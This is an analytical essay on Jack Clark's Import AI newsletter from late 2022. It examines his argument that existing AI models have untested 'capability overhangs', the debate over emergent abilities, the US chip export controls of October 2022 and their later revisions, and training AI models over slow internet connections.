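# Jack Clark's Import AI newsletter, October to December 2022

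## The newsletter, its author and what the nine issues covered

*Import AI* is a roughly weekly newsletter on artificial intelligence (AI) research and policy, written by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Clark says he wants to make a fast-moving technical field "legible" to many people because he believes this will help keep society stable while the technology changes it. The newsletter was still running in 2026, when Clark published *Import AI 480*.

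Nine issues, numbers 304 to 312, came out between 3 October and 13 December 2022. In that quarter the US government restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, Meta put up a public demo of Galactica, a language model for science, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Anthropic also published its paper on Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to be harmless using its own judgements, guided by written principles, instead of human labels of harm. Clark gave most of his space to research papers, datasets and benchmarks rather than to these events. In three issues he used such material to argue that existing models could do more than their makers knew, which he called a "capability overhang".

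### Clark and his employer

Clark came to AI as a journalist. He jokes in his biography that he was the world's only distributed-systems reporter, at the technology news site The Register, and then the world's only neural-network reporter, at Bloomberg. In a piece that Entrepreneur republished, one of his Bloomberg editors remembers him pushing constantly in 2015 to write about AI. When Clark said in 2016 that he was leaving for OpenAI, the editor told him it was a terrible idea. He became OpenAI's policy director and later co-founded Anthropic.

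By late 2022 Clark was also taking part in the policy debates he wrote about. In *Import AI 312* (Clark, 2022), he mentioned a panel on AI governance in Brussels and suggested that lawmakers start working out what negligence or liability standards should apply to developers of super-intelligent systems. A few months later, in *Import AI 320*, he described Anthropic as a place that "influences AI timelines", meaning how soon powerful AI arrives, and listed other bodies through which he made policy recommendations, including the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

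Clark's employer, Anthropic, trains language models in competition with OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and Meta, whose work fills much of the newsletter. As a co-founder, he stands to gain if readers think less of those rivals, or if governments adopt rules that suit a company that doesn't release its models. The former editor now calls Clark a billionaire, presumably because of his share in Anthropic.

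Some of what Clark wrote in the autumn of 2022 looks awkward in this light. In *Import AI 309*, he called OPT "a pretty bad language model built by Facebook" (he still used Meta's old name) and also described OpenAI's efforts to counter bias in its image generator DALL-E as "pretty bad". The nine issues mention Anthropic only once, in *Import AI 307*, where Clark (2022) names it beside OpenAI as a private laboratory with the better kind of language model but does not say that he worked there.

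Still, there is little evidence that he marked rivals down. He explained his verdict on OPT by saying that Meta had built it to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 and that it fell short. In the same issue he was nearly as hard on BLOOM, a model from an international research collaboration. Clark (2022), in *Import AI 310*, also credited Meta with a real achievement in CICERO, a system that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy and talks other players into alliances. His review of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, in *Import AI 304* was an exception, since he later wrote that he rarely covers OpenAI's releases, partly because he used to work there. He never gives this as the reason for an omission in the nine issues. The missing disclosure in issue 307 seems to me a small fault, but it is the clearest one.

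### What an issue looks like

The nine issues contain 47 items, between four and seven each. An item opens with a headline and a one-line teaser, then summarises a paper, product or policy document with a few quotations and numbers. Most items then have a passage headed "Why this matters", where Clark gives his own verdict, and nearly all end with a link to the original. A short piece of science fiction, usually under the title "Tech Tales", follows the last item, along with a list of "things that inspired this story".

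*Import AI 308* (Clark, 2022) opens with a typical item. Linguists and computer scientists had tested DALL-E 2 on eight features of grammar, such as negation and comparison, and found that a request for a man chasing a dog mostly produced a dog chasing a man. Clark admits that he can't see how some of the test sentences would differ in a picture, and concludes that such studies are mostly valuable as a source of new tests. The story at the end of the issue is a few lines of dialogue in which one speaker worries about hurting software that shows features resembling pain, and the other replies that it is only a machine.

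Some of Clark's verdicts are checkable predictions. Clark (2022), in *Import AI 306*, predicted that by December 2023 a model would average over 90% on Mintaka, an Amazon set of 20,000 questions on which the best baseline model scored 38% in English. In other verdicts he changes his mind. Clark, in *Import AI 305*, first thought that AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that discovered faster ways to multiply matrices, offered a ready-made speed-up. He then passed on an objection from people who knew the area better, that the new algorithms help little with the low-precision arithmetic that most machine learning uses. Other verdicts are plainly political, as when Clark (2022), in *Import AI 311*, hoped that the weapons startup Anduril would keep breaking the hold of the older US defence contractors.

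Using the stories as evidence takes more care. They show what Clark was thinking about in a given week, but a character's opinion isn't his, and listing a name among the inspirations doesn't show what he thought of it.

### Language models, compute and human feedback

Most of Clark's arguments in these months concern language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, engineers split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feed the network a stretch of them. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually came next, so the error is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. An algorithm then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error,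 and the process repeats over hundreds of billions of tokens. Engineers don't program grammar, facts or arithmetic into the network. It learns whatever helps it predict the next token, so its developers have to test the finished model to find out what it can do.

This takes a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train or run a model. Laboratories get most of it from GPUs, chips that carry out many calculations at once. Clark reports that BLOOM's makers ran 384 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs for about three and a half months on a French public supercomputer to train the 176-billion-parameter model on 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Training was getting cheaper. Clark cited an estimate from the startup Mosaic that a model as good as GPT-3, which had cost millions of dollars to train in 2020, now cost about $450,000.

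A model trained only this way continues text, and may well follow a question with more questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds a stage in which people rate or compare the model's answers and engineers train a second network to predict those ratings. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the model by trial and reward so that its answers score higher with the second network. Clark thought the resulting models were "way, way better" for most tasks. He compared the difference to that between a machine gun and a pistol, and meant the comparison to cover misuse as well.

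Clark later illustrated the effect of tuning by asking two models for a short story about sentient clocks in the style of Jorge Luis Borges. OpenChatKit, built on a 20-billion-parameter model and tuned to follow instructions, produced a decent opening about brass and copper clocks with tempers of their own. OPT, which had 175 billion parameters but no such tuning, kept repeating itself about being and not being a clock. OpenChatKit's tuning used sample instructions and responses, which is not the same as RLHF, so the parallel is loose. Clark also noted that OPT could produce a much better story with some fiddling.

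### The nine issues

Clark published every week in October and every other week in November. These were the main items:

- Issue 304, 3 October: Meta's Make-A-Video, which generates short videos from text; Whisper; a letter from the US congresswoman Anna Eshoo calling the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion unsafe; CodeGeeX, a Chinese programming model; the falling cost of training.
- Issue 305, 11 October: a study in which GPT-3 imitated the answers of American survey respondents; AlphaTensor; a warning from Microsoft's chief scientific officer about deepfakes that can hold a conversation; the White House's "Bill of Rights" for AI.
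- Issue 306, 17 October: Mintaka; Mind's Eye, a Google method that lets a language model consult a physics simulator; a DeepMind test of how well models understand video; Diplodocus, a forerunner of CICERO.
- Issue 307, 25 October: the chip controls; a possible lawsuit over GitHub's coding assistant Copilot; $101 million in funding for Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion; a plan by the research collective CarperAI to release an RLHF model to the public.
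- Issue 308, 31 October: DALL-E 2 and grammar; a Google method by which a language model improves on its own output; a speech-recognition benchmark; The Stack, 3.1 terabytes of openly licensed code.
- Issue 309, 14 November: bias in image generators; BLOOM; the annual *State of AI Report*; a US intelligence assessment of how China and Russia use personal data and AI.
- Issue 310, 28 November: a list of 137 emergent abilities, skills that small models lack and larger ones show, apparently abruptly; a study of how DeepMind's AlphaZero learns chess; CICERO; DeepMind's use of reinforcement learning to cool buildings.
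- Issue 311, 5 December: GPT-JT, a model that its makers trained over slow internet links; Apple's work to run Stable Diffusion on its own chips; Anduril's $1.48 billion funding round.
- Issue 312, 13 December: a ban on ChatGPT's answers at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers; an Amazon system that cut inventory by about 12%; a Chinese competition in AI security; hot weather that slowed Meta's training of CICERO.

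### The four events against the coverage

| Event | What Clark published about it |
|---|---|
| US chip export controls, 7 October | A three-sentence item in issue 307 and an aside in issue 311 |
| Meta's Galactica demo, November | No item; a benchmark score in issue 313, January 2023 |
| Launch of ChatGPT, 30 November | No item on the launch; a mention among a story's inspirations in issue 311; the Stack Overflow item in issue 312 |
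| Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper, December | No item, in 2022 or in issues 313 to 320 |

Clark wrote little about the chip controls but treated them as important. The first two issues after the 7 October rule didn't mention it, and when he did cover it, he mainly pointed readers to an analysis by Greg Allen of the think tank CSIS. However, he put the item first in the issue and called the measures "a huge deal". He was already following the subject four days before the rule, when he noted that CodeGeeX had been trained on Huawei processors and connected this to an earlier US ban on sales of two Nvidia chips to China.

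The nine issues mention Galactica only once, in an item about PubMedGPT, a small medical model from Stanford and Mosaic. Clark reports that PubMedGPT scored 74.4 on a set of medical questions and Galactica scored 77.6. He gives no opinion of Galactica or its demo.

Clark did later treat ChatGPT as a landmark. In issue 319, early in 2023, he wrote that systems like it had raised awareness of AI in most developed economies in a "significant, irreversible way". He had not yet written anything like that in December 2022. The nearest thing to a verdict on ChatGPT in these issues is the Stack Overflow item, which covers the site's trouble with a flood of wrong answers.

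*Import AI* did not cover the Constitutional AI paper in 2022 or in the next eight issues, and Clark did not give his view of the method in them. The paper appeared in mid-December, around the time of the year's last issue, so its absence from the 2022 issues means little. Its absence from the later issues is more noticeable, because Clark opened issue 313 by saying that most of the papers in it dated from December. He also credited another Anthropic paper, on using language models to write tests of their own behaviour, as an inspiration for that issue's story.

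## Capability overhang: the view that models can do more than their makers know

Clark used "capability overhang" or a close variant four times in October and November 2022, each time to explain why a piece of research mattered. In issue 306, he defined the term as "more capabilities inherent to today's AI systems than we know about".

Clark never set out the argument in one place, but it runs roughly as follows. Developers have to test a language model to learn what it can do, but they can try only a small fraction of possible requests, and the results depend on how they phrase them. Meanwhile, researchers keep finding cheap ways to get much better results from existing models. The capabilities a developer knows about at release are therefore a minimum, and people can later find ways to do more with the same model, including more harm.

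Clark joins three claims here:

- Models have abilities for which nobody has tested them.
- Models do better when people draw their abilities out with better prompts or further training, which researchers call elicitation.
- Models do better when someone connects them to other software.

These need different evidence, and it is doubtful whether the last is about the model at all.

The term echoes the older "hardware overhang", which means computing power that exists before anyone has the software to make good use of it. Once written, that software could run on a huge scale straight away. In Clark's version, the idle resource is the trained model, and nobody has to invent a new kind of AI to use it. A capability overhang is also much harder to measure, since undiscovered abilities can't be counted the way chips can.

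### A language model with a physics simulator

Clark's first example was a tool. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Mind's Eye*, wrote questions of 39 types about simple mechanics and gave them to language models, with and without help from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In one question, Jason throws two baseballs of equal mass horizontally from the same height, X faster than Y, and the model has to work out which lands first. (They land together.) With the simulator, the procedure goes like this:

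1. A small, separate language model turns the question into code for MuJoCo. It replaces relative words with numbers, so that "greater" becomes a 10 for one ball and a 1 for the other, and marks which quantity the question is about.
2. MuJoCo runs the scene and records quantities such as velocity and acceleration.
3. An ordinary program picks out the relevant result and puts it into a stock sentence, here that the two balls take the same time to hit the ground.
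4. The program adds this sentence to the question as a hint, and the large language model answers.

Clark quoted figures showing that Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM went from 39.4% to 92.5%. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 went from 38.2% to 84.2% when the prompt also included five solved examples.

The hint nearly gives the answer away. When Liu and colleagues put false simulation results into the prompt, GPT-3 scored 39.6%, about the same as with no simulator. The physics came from the MuJoCo simulator, and GPT-3 read the hint and applied it to the question. That ability isn't trivial, since a 1.3-billion-parameter version gained only about 10 points from the same hints, while the large one gained 46.

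Clark also called the technique "pretty generic", because it only requires sending data to an outside program and getting data back, but this understates the work involved. The researchers trained the small code-writing model on 200,000 pairs of questions and code, which they generated from templates for the same 39 types of question. A new simulator or type of question would presumably need its own code-writing model.

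Clark compared an explosives expert who has pen and paper with one who has a digital scale, a calculator and laser range-finders. The second is far more dangerous, and anyone judging the risk should look at the expert and the equipment together. But the first expert did not already have the abilities that this equipment provides. Mind's Eye supports Clark's practical point that people can make existing models much more capable with software they already have. It doesn't fit his definition of capability overhang, in which the capabilities are "inherent" to the AI system, unless the system includes every program that someone might one day attach to it.

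### PaLM trained on its own answers

The case for elicitation is stronger. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, PaLM scored 12.5% when asked only for the answer. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) reports that the same model scored 43.0% when the researchers added a request to think step by step, and 70.1% when they also sampled 40 answers and took the most common one. They did not change the model's parameters. Anyone who had tested PaLM only the first way would have badly underrated it.

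Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, trained PaLM on its own reasoning. They sampled 32 worked solutions to each question and kept all those that reached the most common answer. In one of their examples, a family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 main courses and tips 20% of the total. Two of three sampled solutions reach $108, and the third leaves out the appetizer and reaches $96. The two that agree go into the training set. The researchers didn't use an answer key, so the training set included some wrong answers, but answers with broad agreement were usually right.

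The scores below are percentages, all with voting:

| Benchmark | PaLM before | PaLM after | Earlier record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 74.4 | 82.1 | 82.3 |
| DROP (reading with numbers) | 78.2 | 83.0 | 84.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 88.7 | 89.8 | 88.7 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 90.0 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| ANLI-A2 (logical inference) | 64.5 | 66.5 | 64.9 |
| ANLI-A3 (logical inference) | 63.4 | 67.9 | 66.0 |

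Clark called these results "mindblowing" and said that current models were much more powerful than they appeared. That adjective is too strong, since the results beat the four previous records by between 1.1 and 3.4 points. He also described the models as "recursively self-improving" in his headline, but the method was a single round of training on questions that people had supplied. PaLM improved less when it wrote its own questions from ten real ones.

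The results suggest that much of the ability was there before the training. After training, PaLM scored 73.5% on GSM8K with a single answer, up from 56.5% and close to the 74.4% it had previously reached by taking a vote among several answers. It had largely learned to give on the first attempt the answer it used to give most often. But a gain after training doesn't prove on its own that the ability was already there. Huang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the large model's solutions, and its score rose from 5.0% to 33.4%. Some of that gain looks more like new ability learned from the large model than ability the small model already had, and a benchmark score can't distinguish the two.

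### Abilities nobody has tested for

Clark's other two examples concern developers' ignorance of their own models. One is the study of DALL-E 2's grammar, in which the image generator also drew both a man and a woman drinking orange juice when the prompt gave the man water. Discussing the study, Clark wrote that generative models have more "strengths and weaknesses" than their developers realise. *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (2022) had already found that DALL-E 2 often failed to depict very simple relations between objects, so the weakness was real. But it is an odd example of an overhang, because a hidden failure shows that developers don't know their model well without giving any reason to think it can do more than they believe.

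The other example, emergent abilities, fits the term better. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had pointed out that nobody can predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. Jason Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* then collected cases, from three-digit addition to Swahili proverbs. Clark noted that researchers knew of these abilities only because someone had built a dataset and run the test. He asked about the abilities "we haven't thought to test for".

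It is fair to infer that models can do more than their makers know, but the count of 137 entries adds little support. Fifty-one of the entries are exam subjects from one benchmark, and DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla was the first model to score well above chance on 44 of them. This may be a single improvement in answering exam questions, counted 44 times. Another twelve entries are methods, such as step-by-step prompting, that help only large models. They are better evidence that the right method can get more out of a model than that models have skills nobody has tested.

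The history of OpenAI's models gives Clark's view firmer support. Bowman (2023) notes in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that people discovered GPT-3's ability to learn a task from a few examples only after it was trained, and its ability to reason step by step only several months after its wide public release. Bowman compares a developer that pays for a larger model to the buyer of a "mystery box". ChatGPT later let far more people look for abilities that OpenAI's models already had.

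Clark returned to the idea in March 2023, a week or so after OpenAI released GPT-4. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the companies deploying GPT-4 had "a clue" about the full extent of its abilities, and that people would find out together over the coming years. He added that nobody therefore knew the full range of plausible misuses. This version is better than those of 2022 because it is narrower. Clark names the people who don't know and bases his claim on the precedent of GPT-3.

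### When the jump comes from the scoring

Clark had argued in issue 310 that hidden abilities are to be expected because emergence is "inherently unpredictable". *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, disputes that premise and argues that many of the sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

Suppose an answer is *L* tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability *p*. If the tokens are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. Here are five imaginary models, each ten times the size of the one before, answering questions that need ten tokens:

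| Parameters | Chance that each token is right | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 10 billion | 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 100 billion | 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 1 trillion | 90% | 1 | 34.9% |

The second and third columns change by the same amount at each step. The last column stays near zero and then rises sharply, and it would reach 82% at 98% per token. A small test makes the curve look even sharper. With 100 questions, the most likely score for each of the two smallest models is zero, and a researcher might well conclude that they can't do the task at all.

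Schaeffer and colleagues concede that real tokens aren't independent, but the pattern held when they tested GPT-3 models of different sizes. On four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, the jump disappeared once they counted wrong tokens instead of wholly correct answers. When they kept the strict marking and generated more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also went through the abilities that Wei had marked as emergent on BIG-Bench, the largest source for his list. More than 92% of these appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give no credit for a near miss. Schaeffer and colleagues say that some of the published emergent abilities look like products of the analysis, but they don't claim that language models can't have any.

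In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replies that strict marking is often appropriate, since 37 is no use to someone who asks for 15 + 23. He adds that for transcription into the phonetic alphabet, even a smooth measure has a sharp kink. His best argument is that a smooth measure would remove the surprise if researchers could use it to forecast, from small models, when a large one will start getting whole answers right, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could.

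The dispute was still open several years later. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* concludes that smoother measures remove some of the jumps but not others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness as contested.

The objection only partly weakens Clark's argument. It damages his step from unpredictable jumps to hidden abilities, but a skill that grows gradually can stay unknown just as long as one that appears overnight if nobody measures it. The objection applies less to step-by-step prompting and Mind's Eye, because the researchers compared the same model with and without the technique, so size was not a factor. At most, it slightly reduces those gains, because GSM8K gives no credit for a nearly correct solution, and a modest improvement in each step of reasoning can therefore produce a large rise in the score.

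### Elicitation after 2022

Developers now train models to reason step by step, an ability users discovered in GPT-3 after its release. The 2025 survey describes large reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in many steps and which search among possible solutions while they answer. This overhang should therefore be smaller when a new model comes out, though the survey doesn't measure how much remains.

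Tools still add a lot in physics. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) found that language models reason better about a simulation when they also get notes on the patterns in its output. A raw record of the simulation therefore isn't always enough, which fits the careful one-sentence hints in Mind's Eye. *PhysMind* (2026) goes further and rebuilds the scene in a video as a simulation that a program can run. In the paper's tests, Qwen3-VL, a 235-billion-parameter model that takes images and text, answered questions about collisions, friction and bouncing directly and scored 48.96%, the same as random guessing.

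*PhysMind* is also a good example of how to allow for elicitation in a test. Its results table has separate lines for random guessing, a model answering "blind", models answering directly and methods that need extra training, so readers can see what the model achieves alone and what the rest of the set-up adds. A single figure for "the model" would hide this difference, since PaLM scored both 12.5% and 70.1% on the same questions. Even a careful table covers only the methods the researchers thought of, so a low score remains weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. This part of Clark's argument is the most durable, and it doesn't depend on emergence.

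### The Mintaka forecast

Clark forecast that a "one-shot model" would average over 90% on Mintaka by December 2023, which should be easy to check. The forecast was bold, since *Mintaka* (2022) reports that the best baseline scored only 21% on multi-step questions and 9% on counting questions.

It is unclear whether any model reached that level in time. Halfway through the period, *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2023) tested T5 and OPT models of up to 13 billion parameters. They scored between 11% and 27% without added facts, and the best reached 33% with them. These models were much smaller than the leading ones of the time, so the results show how hard the questions were for ordinary models but don't refute Clark.

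Clark's wording is also ambiguous. "One-shot" usually means that the prompt contains one solved example, but he may have meant a single attempt, and he didn't say whether the average is over question types or over Mintaka's nine languages. He also didn't specify a scoring rule, which can greatly change the result. The 13-billion-parameter OPT model scored 26.83% by a looser measure of accuracy and 0.43% when its answer had to match the reference exactly.

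Clark's remark just before the forecast was closer to what happened. He said it would be interesting to see Mintaka used to test language models paired with retrieval systems, which look up facts for the model. Researchers soon used it in much this way. *Large Language Models Meet Knowledge Graphs to Answer Factoid Questions* (2023) combined a model's candidate answers with facts from a database, and *KG-Rank* (2024) put such facts into the prompt. *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines* (October 2026) still used 400 Mintaka questions to test systems that retrieve information and reason over it in several languages.

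## Chip export controls, open models and distributed training

Clark's overhang argument was about existing models. Training new ones takes many advanced chips. The best of these were American, and on 7 October 2022 the US government moved to keep them out of China.

### The rule of 7 October 2022

The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justifies the rule by citing China's use of supercomputers and AI to design weapons, plan military operations and monitor its citizens. *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022) describes a broader aim, saying that the United States had been content to stay relatively ahead in such technologies but now wanted "as large of a lead as possible".

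The main restrictions were these:

- Chips: a seller needs a licence to send China a chip that performs at least 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and can also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second.
- Chipmaking equipment: sellers need a licence for certain advanced tools, and for any US item that they know will go to a Chinese factory making advanced chips. For logic chips, which do the computing, "advanced" means 16 or 14 nanometres or below. For the two main kinds of memory chip, it means 18 nanometres or below (DRAM) and 128 layers or more (NAND).
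- Foreign-made goods: a chip from Taiwan, say, falls under the rule if it is the direct product of specified US software or technology, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is.
- US persons: American citizens, permanent residents, US companies and anyone inside the United States need a licence to ship or service even non-American goods for China's advanced chip factories.

BIS reviews most applications with a "presumption of denial", so the licence requirement is close to a ban. It considers applications case by case when they are for factories in China that belong to American or allied companies.

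The export controls applied only to chips that met both the speed and the interconnect threshold. Laboratories train large models on many chips that constantly exchange data, so the interconnect threshold was a way to cover data-centre chips and exempt those in games consoles. It also left an obvious gap, because a manufacturer could slow a chip's links without reducing its processing speed and sell it legally.

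### Allen's four chokepoints

Clark called Greg Allen's analysis the single best thing to read on the controls. Allen (2022), in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, answered critics who thought that a ban on selling Nvidia's chips would simply hand Nvidia's customers to Chinese rivals. He argued that the rule blocked each way out in turn:

1. Chinese companies can't buy the best AI chips. Nvidia had about 95% of AI chip sales in China, partly because programmers relied on its CUDA software.
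2. They might design their own, but the leading chip-design software is American. Factories abroad also depend on US equipment, and would risk losing it if they made high-end AI chips to Chinese designs.
3. They might manufacture the chips at home, but this too takes US equipment, along with regular help from the engineers who maintain it. China's most advanced manufacturer of logic chips, SMIC, had reached mass production at 14 nanometres only that year, eight years after Intel.
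4. They might build their own equipment, but the rule also restricts the American components they would need.

Clark summarised this by saying the measures were "designed to destroy China's burgeoning chip industry", which is a little too broad. Allen wrote that the US government was trying to put particular firms and production lines out of business, but he also warned that China might turn to older types of chip, which the rule mostly did not restrict and which washing machines and cars still use.

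Clark added that the Chinese government would probably respond. China responded by bringing a complaint to the World Trade Organization in December 2022 and restricting its exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, the following year. This was a safe prediction, though, and Clark did not say whether he thought the controls would work.

Allen was more specific about how the controls might fail. Chinese cloud companies could buy 10% more chips than they needed for their data centres abroad and smuggle the surplus home. He had a precedent for this. After the United States stopped Intel from selling its Xeon processors to a Chinese military university in 2015, the university bought them through shell companies and kept building supercomputers with them. He also thought that BIS had too little money and staff for its new job, and that the controls needed support from Europe,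 Japan and South Korea.

### GPT-JT and training over slow links

Clark raised a different way around the controls in issue 311, when he covered GPT-JT, a 6-billion-parameter model from the startup Together. Its developers trained it on a mixed set of GPUs with connections of at most 1 gigabit per second, compared with 100 gigabits or more in a data centre.

Slow connections matter because developers split training across machines that must exchange large amounts of data. Together used four copies of the model, each learning from different text. In the standard method, each copy sends out its proposed change to every parameter after every step, and all the copies apply the average. With 6 billion parameters at two bytes each, one set of changes comes to 12 gigabytes. Sending it takes about one second at 100 gigabits per second and more than a minute and a half at 1 gigabit. With this method,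 each machine would have exchanged 633 terabytes over the whole training run, which Together's *Releasing GPT-JT powered by open-source AI* (2022) puts at 1,440 hours, or 60 days, of communication alone.

Together cut this to 12.7 terabytes, a fiftieth of the original amount. It adapted an optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) from its earlier research and had the machines skip many exchanges at random, training their own copies in between. Communication then added less than 50% to the training time. Developers can't skip exchanges indefinitely, because the copies drift apart and their average becomes less useful.

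Clark thought this threatened the "political economy of AI", in which a few groups with big centralised computers had led the field. He suggested that losing the best GPUs might matter less to China if its authoritarian government could pool computers across a country of more than a billion people. But he called GPT-JT "tiny" and said it was unclear whether groups that pooled computers could match the large companies' models.

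There was more reason for doubt than Clark mentioned. Together made GPT-JT by training GPT-J, an existing model from the research collective EleutherAI, on another 3.53 billion tokens, while a full training run uses hundreds of billions. Clark wrote in his headline in issue 311 that a distributed team had trained the model, and he did not describe the work as fine-tuning until issue 320. Skipping exchanges also does not reduce the number of calculations, so a country that pools ordinary computers still needs enough of them to do the work and has to pay for the electricity.

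The method kept improving. For OpenChatKit, the chatbot model that Clark tested in issue 320, Together reduced communication from 172 terabytes to 1.95 terabytes, and fine-tuning over 1-gigabit links ran 93.2% as fast as in a data centre. Clark concluded that AI would become harder to govern, because regulators can supervise a few large computing sites more easily than many scattered ones.

### Stability AI and CarperAI

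Open weights are another way around a shortage of chips, because anyone who downloads a trained model benefits from compute that someone else paid for. Together had done this with GPT-J. Clark covered two such projects and the chip controls in issue 307, but he did not connect the projects to the controls.

Stability AI had raised $101 million after giving away the weights of Stable Diffusion. The company said more than 200,000 developers had downloaded and licensed the model, and it planned to make money from services built on its free models. Clark joked that it had raised a lot of capital for a company "commoditizing itself". He placed Stability AI at one extreme of the debate over how freely AI models should spread. He thought the outcome of that debate would have a major influence on AI development, but he did not take a side.

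The other project was CarperAI's plan for an open language model trained with RLHF. Public models such as OPT and BLOOM lacked this tuning and had been trained on too little text for their size, a common problem that DeepMind had demonstrated with Chinchilla. CarperAI planned to fix both problems, and Clark expected the result to be by far the most capable language model on the open internet. He welcomed the chance for researchers to study a good RLHF model without restrictions, but warned that people could also do more harm with it.

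Meta's LLaMA was the first to reach that point, at least in raw ability. Its weights leaked in early 2023, and people were soon running the smaller versions on laptops. Once that happens, Clark wrote, it is "basically 'game over'" for anyone hoping to control a model's use. The consequences for the chip controls are more limited, because a country can use a leaked or published model but still needs chips to train a better one.

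### The case for the controls and the case against

Supporters and critics of export controls disagree about how long a shortage of the best chips can hold a country back. Efficient training, smuggling, rented compute, domestic chips and open weights might together make up for the shortage.

Supporters can defend the controls without showing that they stop Chinese AI. Allen expected the US government to keep the performance threshold fixed while chips elsewhere improved, so China's disadvantage would grow every year. CNAS (2023), another Washington think tank, called an American edge in advanced chips "absolutely essential" to leadership in AI. More efficient methods don't obviously cancel that edge, since American laboratories can use them on more chips.

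Critics reply that the controls damage the industry they are supposed to protect. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* warns that the controls will cripple American makers of chipmaking equipment, and cites a 2024 New York Federal Reserve study that found significant costs to US firms. Chinese companies that can't rely on American suppliers also have a strong reason to buy from Chinese ones. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* contrasts the 2022 controls, which the United States imposed alone, with older ones that many countries had agreed on. When many countries restrict the same goods, it is harder for a buyer to switch to another supplier.

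### How the rules changed

The US government has revised the controls repeatedly, often to close a gap in the previous version and sometimes to loosen them:

- In October 2023, BIS dropped the interconnect threshold, as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* reports, so slower links no longer exempted a fast chip.
- In December 2024, it blacklisted another 140 organisations from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore because it saw a risk that they would divert restricted goods, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.
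- In January 2025, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to the whole world and to the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it.
- In January 2026, the government reopened a route for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, while Congress was discussing limits on renting chips through the cloud. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says that the two moves sent mixed signals.
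- Later in 2026, it restricted foreign access to the most advanced models of Clark's own company, Anthropic, a step that American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* treats as an extension of export controls from chips to AI systems.

The largest legal gap in the export controls was that a Chinese company could not import the best chips but could rent them in a data centre abroad, such as one in Malaysia. Wise notes in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* that BIS did not count cloud computing as an export at the start of 2026. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to change this.

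In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a new rule under its existing powers. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule should prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the controls. Under the rule, a seller needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

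Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip at the 2022 speed threshold scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, so the limit equals 2,500 such chips. BLOOM's makers used 384 chips of about that speed. Existing data centres above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass chips on. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, too recently to show results.

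### Distributed training since GPT-JT

Clark continued to follow distributed training, writing about INTELLECT-1, a model that the company Prime Intellect trained with computers from many contributors. He argued that if the method worked well, it would undermine a basic assumption of AI policy, that governments can control the most advanced AI by monitoring large clusters of computers.

So far, training over the internet is nowhere near that point. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, leading models such as xAI's Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest models trained this way, which include INTELLECT-1 and the 40-billion-parameter Consilience. The training of Covenant-72B, a later 72-billion-parameter model, showed that communication need not be the obstacle. The machines spent about 70 seconds exchanging data for every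 20 minutes of computing, over 500-megabit connections. They sent only the largest changes to the parameters, rounded these to 2 bits each and saved the rest for a later exchange. Clark covered that project too, and *Permissionless Scaling* credits him with pointing out that the model's performance was far from the frontier.

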